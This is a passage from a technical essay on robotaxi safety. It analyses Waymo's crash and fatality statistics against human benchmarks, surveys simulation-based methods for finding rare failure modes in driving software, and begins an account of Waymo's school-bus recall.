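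In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper used the deaths to argue against Waymo's safety claims in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), citing a calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo had then reported two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles, which was worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. By June the same two deaths came to one per 136 million miles, which was better than the average. After the Dallas crash the figure was one per 102 million. With so few deaths, the result depends heavily on the date of the calculation.

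Raifman's comparison is also uneven. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, but the calculation for Waymo divides the San Francisco death by Waymo's miles alone, even though the crash involved several vehicles. Waymo illustrates the problem with police-reported crashes in 2022, which involved about 1.8 vehicles each on average. The rate at which human-driven vehicles were in crashes was therefore about 1.8 times the number of crashes per mile. The factor for fatal crashes may differ, but it must be above one. On the other hand, the comparison favors Waymo in that its cars are often empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could die.

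A fleet has to drive a long way before its death rate is reliable. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that about 300 million miles with no deaths would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet has no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo was then giving 50,000 rides a week, and at that rate it would have needed about 20 years to drive that far. The mid-2026 fleet does so in about 17 months. However, if there have been three deaths, the same test requires about 775 million miles in total.

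According to Zipper, Koopman has more recently estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. He would also "reset the odometer" after each major software update, because an update can make the cars more dangerous. At 4 million miles a week, a single version would need well over a year to reach even 300 million miles. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology, but it agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions from deaths alone.

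The share of deaths caused by system failures is even harder to measure than the death rate. None of the three Waymo deaths is known to have been caused by one. If the true share were s, the chance of seeing none in three deaths would be (1 − s)³, which falls to 5 per cent when s is 0.63. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is therefore 63 per cent, and it covers system failures of every kind. Adding the Uber death would make the share one in four, with a two-sided interval from under 1 to 81 per cent, but it makes little sense to combine a supervised test car from 2018 with today's driverless cars.

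The upper bound would fall below 10 per cent after 29 deaths with no system failure among them. At one death per 100 million miles, 29 deaths would correspond to 2.9 billion miles, or about 14 years of driving at the mid-2026 rate. If Waymo reaches its reported goal of 20,000 cars and each drives as much as now, those miles would take about three years.

The number of system-failure deaths per mile is a little easier to bound. There have been none in 307 million miles, so a rate above about 0.98 per 100 million miles is unlikely at the 95 per cent level. This only just rules out the system in the earlier worked example, whose ten common failure modes and 500 rare ones together caused 1.0 death per 100 million miles. The rare modes alone caused 0.5, and at that rate there would be a 22 per cent chance of no deaths in 307 million miles. The death rate from rare failures could therefore be nearly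 half the human rate, even though no such death has happened yet.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main safety claim is based on crashes that happen more often than deaths. It counts the crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. Its human benchmark uses mileage and police-recorded crashes from the counties where it operates, weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and excludes freeways, where Waymo says its own mileage is still limited.

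The table gives the results to June 2026, with crash counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only the uncertainty in Waymo's count.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, and number expected of humans | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
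| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3, against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183, against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80, against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13, against 288 | 95% (92–98%) |

For the "any injury" row, Waymo raises the human figure to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It does not adjust the figure for serious injuries, so the benchmark in the first row may be slightly too low. Even the low end of the interval is a large reduction. In the previous edition, which covered the period to March 2026, Waymo had 94 per cent fewer serious or fatal crashes over 220.6 million miles, which also implies three crashes. The fleet then drove another 50 million miles with no increase in that count. Human drivers would have had about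 11 such crashes over that distance.

The first row counts deaths and serious injuries together. By Waymo's definitions, the San Francisco and Tempe deaths should account for two of its three crashes, leaving one in which nobody died. At the national average, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so around 55 of their 58 expected crashes would be non-fatal. Nearly all of the 95 per cent reduction is therefore in serious injuries that people survive. For deaths alone, the comparison is roughly two against three, which is no evidence of a difference.

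Both of those deaths involved other drivers' mistakes or misconduct, and a car waiting at a red light can do little about somebody speeding into the queue, so they don't show that the software is worse at preventing deaths than injuries. Waymo's figures by crash type show the same limitation. There were 12 crashes at junctions in which an airbag opened, against an expected 241, and none involving only one vehicle, against an expected 54. The reductions in such crashes were smaller for head-on collisions, with 9 against an expected 13, and for secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision leads to another, with 19 against an expected 30. Neither of these smaller reductions is statistically significant.

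### Outside checks

The insurance institute's study supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less, although it covers an earlier period and a broader set of crashes. Teoh and colleagues narrowed 1,692 federal reports from all companies to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automated system driving. They then read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. Their answer was yes or possibly for 22 per cent of the crashes, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

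Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same urban areas, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but the service there had only begun in 2024 and the sample was small. The smaller gain in San Francisco may be partly because IIHS didn't weight its benchmark towards the streets Waymo uses most.

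*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers between 2021 and 2024. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company, but it can't show whether the cars crash less often overall. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars was between a fifth and a little over half of the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the driverless car was the one behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was the one in front. Among human drivers the two are equally common. These results give some independent support to the crash-type pattern in Waymo's data.

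Jang also found that about 52 per cent of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. In Jang's severity comparison, somebody was injured in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of crashes with human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when a passenger was in the car, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo's best answer is that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags opened fell by about as much as injuries did.

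None of these checks is entirely independent of the companies. Waymo supplies the mileage that the institute used, and the operators write the crash narratives. Jang used a language model to sort the narratives and found that it tended to follow the operator's framing. From the text, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was, so Jang relied on the contact data for the rear-end result. A human reader might do better than the model, but would still depend on the company's account.

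### Who caused the injuries?

Estimating the share of harm that comes from system failures depends more on the causes of crashes than on their total number. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody drove into it from another direction or hit it while it was moving. Fault was mixed or unclear in four, and in the other two nothing touched the Waymo.

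One of those last two is the clearest example in the set of a system failure that could have killed someone. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles passed it safely. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The two people in the truck reported back pain and declined to go to hospital.

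Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out a crash like this because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The rule is reasonable because police records of human crashes don't list vehicles that nothing touched, so counting them only for Waymo would distort the comparison. But the rule also excludes harm from some system failures, such as when a car stops in a dangerous place and causes a crash without being hit. The federal reports include such crashes, so they are the better source for the fatality share.

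The four unclear cases involved different behaviour. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying put after a crash is usually right, and Cruise's car had failed to do it, but here it prolonged the harm. In Palo Alto a cyclist rode into a Waymo that had stopped in a crosswalk, and in Phoenix another vehicle hit one that had braked for a dog. In Santa Monica a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school after braking, according to the company, from 17 to 6 mph. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

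A system failure may have contributed to five of the 78 crashes (the freeway crash and the four unclear cases), or about 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 14 per cent. The count depends on judgement, and Understanding AI also mentions two possible cases of braking for no good reason and at least one crash in which the Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone. Adding those three would raise the figure to about 10 per cent. Both estimates are far more informative than the 63 per cent bound calculated from deaths, but they cover injury and airbag crashes, most of which were not life-threatening.

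Further serious injuries have occurred since that review. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt. According to The Machine Record, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach in July hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. Two further reports from The Machine Record describe a September crash in Los Angeles, in which a wrong-way SUV struck a slowing Waymo, and an October crash in Atlanta, in which a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo. By Waymo's account, another driver began the sequence of events in all four crashes.

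The Scottsdale crash falls within the period of Waymo's latest figures, yet the figures for the Phoenix area imply only one serious or fatal crash in each of the March and June editions. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if police report it as serious, and lists the severity as unknown until it has the police report, which may explain why the count did not rise. One more crash would lower the overall reduction only from 95 to 93 per cent, but it would raise Waymo's count by a third.

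### When serious injuries are a poor guide to deaths

Zipper objects that Waymo "lumps fatalities together with serious injuries", for which records are less complete. Waymo replies that deaths are too few to assess on their own, and that excluding deaths would be worse, because a technology that killed people but rarely injured them would then look safe. This is a good answer to the suspicion that combining the two hides deaths. If each of Waymo's three serious crashes had killed one person, its death rate would have been 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average.

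There is also a physical reason to expect deaths and serious injuries to rise and fall together. Many serious crashes differ from fatal ones only by a few miles per hour, the angle of impact or the age of the person hit, so a system that brakes earlier and keeps to the speed limit should reduce both. Waymo also says it reconstructed fatal crashes by human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in each role. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a reconstruction of human crashes can't include mistakes that only software makes.

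The proxy fails when rare failures kill a much larger fraction of the people they seriously hurt than ordinary crashes do. The human figures above work out to roughly 20 serious or fatal crashes per death. In the earlier worked example, after engineers have removed nine tenths of the deaths from common failure modes, common modes cause 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles and rare modes cause 0.5. If common modes still cause 20 serious or fatal crashes per death, but every serious crash from a rare mode kills one person, then common modes cause 1.0 serious or fatal crash per 100 million miles and rare modes cause 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

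This hypothetical fleet's rate of serious or fatal crashes would be 93 per cent below the benchmark of 21 per 100 million miles, almost as large a reduction as Waymo reports. But its death rate, 0.55 per 100 million miles, would be only 50 per cent below the national rate, and rare failures would cause 91 per cent of those deaths. Over 271.3 million miles, the hypothetical fleet would have about four serious or fatal crashes. Waymo had three, which is too close to four to distinguish its fleet from the hypothetical one.

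The causes of the crashes are mild evidence against this possibility. None of the known deaths fits the description of a rare failure, and in the example the chance of no such death by August 2026 is 22 per cent. Investigators may also fail to recognise a system failure, and outsiders can rarely examine a car's logs.

Speed could also change the ratio of deaths to serious injuries. Liu, who described the curse of rarity with Feng, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. He also suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier. Failing to detect a stationary obstacle may injure passengers at 25 mph but is much more likely to kill them at 65 mph. As Waymo adds freeway miles, the q of an existing failure mode could therefore rise even if its λ stays the same, and a benchmark limited to surface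 streets would not show the increase.

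## How long does a rare failure stay hidden, and can it be found sooner?

A failure mode stays hidden until a car encounters the conditions that trigger it and someone works out what went wrong. Better monitoring can speed up the diagnosis, but it can't make those conditions occur any sooner. To avoid that wait, engineers have to provoke the failure away from public roads, usually in simulation.

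### Waiting for the first occurrence

If a failure mode happens λ times per mile and the fleet drives M miles a week, the average wait for its first occurrence is 1/(λM) weeks. At Waymo's mid-2026 rate of about 4 million miles a week, a failure that occurs once per 100 million miles first appears after 25 weeks on average.

The actual wait can be much shorter or longer. The chance of driving n miles without the failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λn). After 25 weeks, when λn equals 1, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the failure has not happened. That chance falls to 5 per cent after 75 weeks, when λn reaches 3.

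The table compares today's fleet with one five times as large, which is roughly Waymo's reported goal, and with a national fleet that covers all 3.32 trillion miles driven in America each year.

| Occurrence rate | Average wait, 4 million miles a week | Wait for a 95% chance, 4 million miles a week | Average wait, 20 million miles a week | Average wait, national fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 42 hours | 5 days | 8 hours | 9 seconds |
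| Once per 100 million miles | 25 weeks | 75 weeks | 5 weeks | 16 minutes |
| Once per 10 billion miles | 48 years | 144 years | 10 years | 26 hours |
| Once per 100 billion miles | 480 years | 1,440 years | 96 years | 11 days |

A failure mode that occurs once per 10 billion miles would probably never appear in today's fleet before the company replaced the software. In the national fleet, it would occur about 330 times a year. If one in ten of those occurrences killed somebody, it would cause 33 deaths a year.

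Even a fast-growing fleet may not reveal the rarest failures soon. If Waymo's weekly mileage rose steadily from 4 million to 20 million over fourteen months, its cars would drive about 730 million miles. A failure mode that occurs once per 100 million miles would appear about seven times, but any particular mode that occurs once per 10 billion miles would have only a 7 per cent chance of appearing.

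### What a clean record can rule out

The same formula gives the rule of three. If a failure has not happened in n miles, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate, λ, is below 3 per n miles. A failure that has never occurred in Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles therefore probably has a λ below one per 90 million miles.

The rule works for a failure that somebody has named in advance and would have noticed. It is much less reassuring for a long list of possible failures. If a system had 1,000 failure modes that each occurred on average once per 90 million miles, about 50 would still not have appeared after 271.3 million miles, and nobody could tell from the record which ones.

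In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. They used the formula C = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, n is the number of failure-free miles and C is the confidence level. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

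Measuring the death rate of a fleet that does have deaths takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate near the human one to within 20 per cent would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

Models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all called for billions of miles of driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that they relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and offers a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is sound for small counts, but it hardly affects the two RAND figures above. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula, and at 96 deaths the bell curve is a good approximation.

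In 2016 Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives that far in little more than two days. It covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, so RAND's conclusion that fleets would need decades no longer holds for the test requiring that distance. Driving the 8.8 billion miles would still take 42 years at the mid-2026 rate.

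Both figures concern the total death rate, and a single rare mode contributes only a tiny part of it. In the earlier example, each of the 500 rare modes caused one death per 100 billion miles. A company that looked only at deaths would need 300 billion miles without a death from one such mode to show that the mode was no worse than that.

### Deaths before and during a repair

If people recognise a failure mode after it has happened k times, and each occurrence causes q deaths on average, the expected number of deaths before recognition is k × q. This number does not depend on λ or the size of the fleet, although a larger fleet reaches the kth occurrence sooner.

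If q is 0.1, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths per mode even if engineers understand each failure the first time it happens and repair it instantly. Across the 500 rare modes in the worked example, that adds up to 50 expected deaths.

Fleet size matters once the repair begins. While engineers write and test the change, the cars keep driving, and the expected number of further deaths is λ × q × the miles driven in the meantime. Take a mode with a λ of one per 100 million miles, a q of 0.1 and a repair that takes six weeks:

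- At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives 24 million miles during the repair, and the expected toll is 0.024 deaths.
- At national scale, it drives about 383 billion miles, and the expected toll is about 380 deaths.

Expected deaths before recognition equal those during the repair when k more occurrences are expected during the repair. For this mode, with k at 1, that happens when the fleet drives about 17 million miles a week, just under the weekly total for 20,000 cars at today's mileage per car. Most of the expected deaths come before recognition in smaller fleets but during the repair in larger ones, where an interim remedy becomes more valuable than a quick permanent one. If the national operator could start keeping its cars away from the trigger within a day, expected deaths during the repair would fall from 380 to about 9.

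The formula k × q also assumes that recognition depends only on the number of occurrences. In a very large fleet it would also depend on time, because people need hours or days to study even one crash. In the five days companies have to report a fatal crash, a national fleet would have about 455 more occurrences of the example failure mode and 45 more deaths. A company's engineers would presumably notice well before then, but they would have to act within hours to keep k small.

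### What delays recognition

The first occurrence of a dangerous fault is often harmless. If q is 0.1 and each fatal occurrence kills one person, nine occurrences in ten kill nobody. A company that recognised the fault only when somebody died would need ten occurrences on average, and the expected number of deaths by then would be 1, compared with 0.1 if it recognised the fault at the first occurrence. For a mode that occurs once per 100 million miles, ten occurrences would take nearly five years at 4 million miles a week. A fault can therefore stay in the software for a long time without causing harm that draws attention to it, as happened with a defect involving flooded roads that had been in Waymo's cars since 2022.

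Even a crash may not reveal its cause. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes a simulated crash by OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. Direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to its estimate of where the car in front was. The planning software made too little allowance for that uncertainty, used an estimated position that had shifted well forward, and accelerated into the car. Neither part failed badly on its own, so engineers who examined the two separately would not have found the problem. A second crash from the same fault, in rain or at a different speed, might look unrelated.

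Missing reports also delay discovery. For human drivers, Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and an estimate of 382 when unreported crashes are included. A driverless car records its own trips, so its operator should miss far fewer collisions. Outsiders may still not learn of incidents that cause no crash, because those records can stay in the company's files.

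### Noticing more of the occurrences

Near-miss monitoring is the most direct way to reduce k. Suppose a company recognises every fatal occurrence of the example mode and, by reviewing its logs, one in five harmless occurrences. It would then recognise 28 per cent of all occurrences. The average k would fall from 10 to about 3.6, the expected deaths from 1 to 0.36, and the average wait from 250 weeks to 89. If it recognised every occurrence, the expected deaths would fall to 0.1 and the average wait to 25 weeks.

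Near-miss alerts are usually based on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used a threshold of 1.5 seconds in simulated tests of a driverless truck's software. One set of 300 runs produced nine collisions and ten near misses, so including the near misses roughly doubled the number of events to study. On average, the runs that ended in a collision crossed the threshold 2.24 seconds before impact.

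A modest team could review the alerts even from a large fleet. The automated rules that Waymo's researchers used to search for long-tail scenarios picked out about one mile in 930. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 4,300 miles to review more closely. But any filter reflects what its designers considered dangerous. A filter based on time to collision would not flag a car that stops in a freeway lane before anyone comes up behind it, or one that drives past a school bus when no child is crossing.

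Cameras outside the car can record faults that the company's filter misses or that the company does not disclose. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, uses data from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit for simulations. The sensors identify each road user's type, speed and direction, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time of AV* (2023), an announcement from CCAT, a federally funded transport research centre. Similar sensors could also be used to look for odd behaviour by driverless cars.

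Outside cameras can record a failure only where they are watching, which limits their use for the rarest failures. If they watched 1 per cent of the places where a trigger arises, they would record about one occurrence in a hundred, and the average wait to record a failure that happens once per 100 million miles would be 48 years at today's mileage. Cameras are much better suited to faults that recur often, such as the one with school buses.

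### Making rare events common in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of cars at once without risking injury. But if it reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully, dangerous events are as rare in it as they are on the road. Estimating a probability p with a typical relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) random runs. If one run in 10 million ends in a crash, estimating the crash probability with a typical relative error of 10 per cent takes about a billion runs.

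Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for the change. Engineers start with a model of normal traffic, which gives each sequence of events x a probability P(x). They replace it with a model of more dangerous traffic, which gives x a probability q(x). (Here q does not stand for lethality.) They then run the driving software in the more dangerous traffic, weight each crash by P(x)/q(x), and average over all runs.

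For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once per million normal runs, and the hostile model raises this to once per hundred. Each crash that follows a cut-in counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 10,000 hostile runs produce 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one per 5 million normal runs. Random simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce one such crash.

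The estimate is unbiased as long as the hostile model can produce every sequence that could cause a crash. The hard part is choosing which events to make more common, because traffic has so many variables that a poor choice can make the estimate less precise than random simulation would.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when one of the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous while the others keep driving normally. To get around the curse of rarity, they trained it only on safety-critical moments. In one training comparison, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, while a network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

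In the basic test, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. In normal traffic it crashed about once in 6 million runs, and random simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate that rate to within 30 per cent. In hostile traffic it crashed about once in 300 runs. After weighting the results to reflect normal traffic, Feng and colleagues got an equally precise estimate from 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. The saving was similar on a simulated German roundabout. On two physical test tracks, where a real car reacted to virtual traffic, they needed 156 and 117 tests instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million.

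These savings apply to measuring the overall crash rate, and finding every failure mode is harder. The 91,000 runs would have contained roughly 290 crashes, probably none of them from a mode that causes one in 10,000 crashes in that environment. Missing that mode would barely change the estimated crash rate, but if its q is unusually high, even an accurate crash rate could be a poor predictor of deaths.

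### Approaching a failure in stages

Norden and colleagues started from a different technique, multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. The program runs a batch of random simulations and ranks them by how close each came to a collision. It discards the safest, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, and randomly changes the copies so they differ. It then repeats this with a stricter standard of danger. If each round keeps the most dangerous tenth and the fourth round reaches the chosen definition of failure, the probability of failure is about 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

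Splitting's advantage over random simulation grows as the event becomes rarer. For an event with probability p, the relative variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/p with random simulation, but only with the logarithm of 1/p with splitting. In the OpenPilot tests, however, random simulation was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000.

Once splitting had produced a set of failures, the researchers trained a generative model on them to produce many more, using importance weights to keep the estimate unbiased. This needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling to reach the same precision. They defined a failure as coming within 0.1 seconds of a collision, which happened in about one in 10,000 ten-second simulations, or once per 1,250 miles. The failures fell into four groups, split by sun or rain and by a large or small speed difference between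 the vehicles.

That failure rate is 80,000 times as high as one per 100 million miles, so the test does not show how well the method works on a much safer system. It is also not OpenPilot's real crash rate, because the simulation left out the supervising driver OpenPilot depends on and the radar that most cars with the system had in 2019.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it as a loop:

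1. A learning program, the solver, chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's sudden movement or an error in where the car perceives another vehicle.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the driving software respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward based on both, and adjusts its next choices to increase it.

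The reward favours plausible disturbances, since almost any car will crash if enough goes wrong at once. Some versions of the method also penalise runs that end safely, with a larger penalty the further the car stayed from a collision, which guides the solver towards runs that come closer to one. The solver treats the driving software as a black box, so an outside tester can use the method without seeing the code.

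The method had an early success in aviation, where researchers used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), they found several categories of near collision and reported them to the developers, and their results became part of the case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by an older search technique, and did so more efficiently.

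Until recently, nearly all such tests used simple research software that often crashes the vehicle. Warner and colleagues tried the method on a commercial planner from Torc Robotics, a driverless truck company that supported the study. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. A standard research planner crashed in 40.1 per cent of random simulations, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000. By the rule of three, this puts the commercial planner's crash rate in this scenario below about one in 670.

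The researchers then trained two search programs for 1,000 runs each. In 300 further runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision 94.6 per cent of the time, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. The other program generates disturbances with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. It caused a collision only 3.1 per cent of the time, at about 52 cents per collision, but its disturbances were much more plausible and more varied.

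Adaptive stress testing tended to find one pattern and repeat it. For a company whose vehicles have hundreds of latent failure modes, 284 collisions from a few patterns may be less useful than the nine from the diffusion model. Four of those nine were uninformative because the truck could not physically have avoided them. The other five were planner failures that 2,000 random runs had not revealed.

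The programs were designed to search for failures, so the collision percentages do not estimate λ. The size of the position errors also came from an assumed upper limit on sensor error, not from measurements of a real sensor, so a fault that needs the largest allowed errors might never occur on a road.

Other recent methods bring smaller gains in the number of failures found. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a method that predicts which moments in a simulated drive are risky and concentrates further tests there. Its failure rate averaged 129 per cent higher than random selection's across two research driving systems, with gains of 187 per cent for one and 37 per cent for the other. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines many easy-to-run tests on a stand-in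 with a few on the system of interest, and uses the differences between the two sets of results to correct the predictions. This method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing methods. These gains may be more useful to an engineer than a 2,000-fold saving in estimating a failure rate, because each new failure is something to repair.

### Failures that the simulator cannot produce

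A search program can find a failure only if the simulator can produce it, so the choices that make a test practical to run also determine which failures it cannot find. Norden and colleagues note that no search algorithm, including their own, can correct for unrealistic graphics or models of human behaviour.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system (ADS), in about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity's streets with hostile traffic. They estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault that nobody had told them to look for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path, hit an error and got stuck. This happened only when the vehicles were in particular relative positions, so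 a fixed list of test scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The simulated traffic in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched real crashes unusually well. Each simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while, and the researchers adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan roads.

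But the test gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of making it interpret camera and lidar data. It could not have revealed the fault behind the robotaxi crash with an articulated bus, when tracking software ignored half of the bus, or the changing classifications that preceded Elaine Herzberg's death. Liu and colleagues say the two main gaps between their simulator and reality are the quality of simulated sensor data and human behaviour, which is hard to reproduce over long periods. They suggest newer sensor simulators as a remedy for the first.

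Feng and colleagues likewise varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so their test did not cover flooded streets. Adding weather would help. But simulation does not find a fault sooner if nobody has imagined its trigger, so the waiting times for road driving still apply to such faults.

This is a good reason to keep looking for failures after deployment. Koopman and Wagner note that the 2019 revision of ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, added a section on monitoring vehicles in the field. They consider this monitoring essential alongside repeated testing and repair during development.

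### Estimating what remains unseen

A company can estimate how much is still hidden by applying Good–Turing estimation to its failure log. If N₁ of the N recorded failures are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about N₁/N.

Suppose a fleet records 40 failures in 40 million miles, or ten weeks of driving at today's rate. Engineers sort them by cause and find two kinds that happened nine times each, two that happened five times each, two that happened twice each and eight that happened once each. N₁ is 8, so the next failure has about an 8/40, or 20 per cent, chance of being a new kind.

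Suppose the engineers repair all 14 known kinds of failure perfectly. The fleet used to fail once per million miles, and a fifth of those failures came from kinds not yet in the log, so it will still fail about once per 5 million miles, or every nine days. If one in ten of these failures is fatal, they will cause 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. If only one in 2,000 is fatal, they will cause 0.01 deaths over the same distance. The log gives a usable estimate of how often unseen failures happen, but the share that is fatal has to be estimated from other evidence.

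A related formula gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* traces it to a 1984 paper by Chao on counting species. The formula divides the square of N₁ by twice the number of kinds seen exactly two times. Here that gives 64 ÷ 4, or 16. If there were exactly 16 unseen kinds, all equally common, each would occur once per 80 million miles and take 20 weeks on average to appear. If there were more, each would be rarer and take longer.

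With only eight single occurrences, the true figure could easily be 10 or 35 per cent rather than 20. The estimate also depends on sorting failures correctly. If an engineer treats two crashes with the same cause as unrelated, N₁ rises by two. The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble the logged driving. A new city, a first winter with snow or a major software release can add failure modes that no count of past failures would predict.

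## Did the fix for passing stopped school buses work?

Waymo's November 2025 update did not stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, and it may not have reduced the problem much. Violations continued in Austin, Texas, for about two months after every car had the new software. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, so a later change may have worked better. This was a favourable case for patching because the fault was far more common than the rare failure modes in the earlier example, cameras recorded it, and school buses run at known times and stop with flashing red lights.

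### From the software release to the recall

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, after the update a car yielding to a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

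The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the sign that swings out from its side. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it near children getting off. The Atlanta event led NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October.

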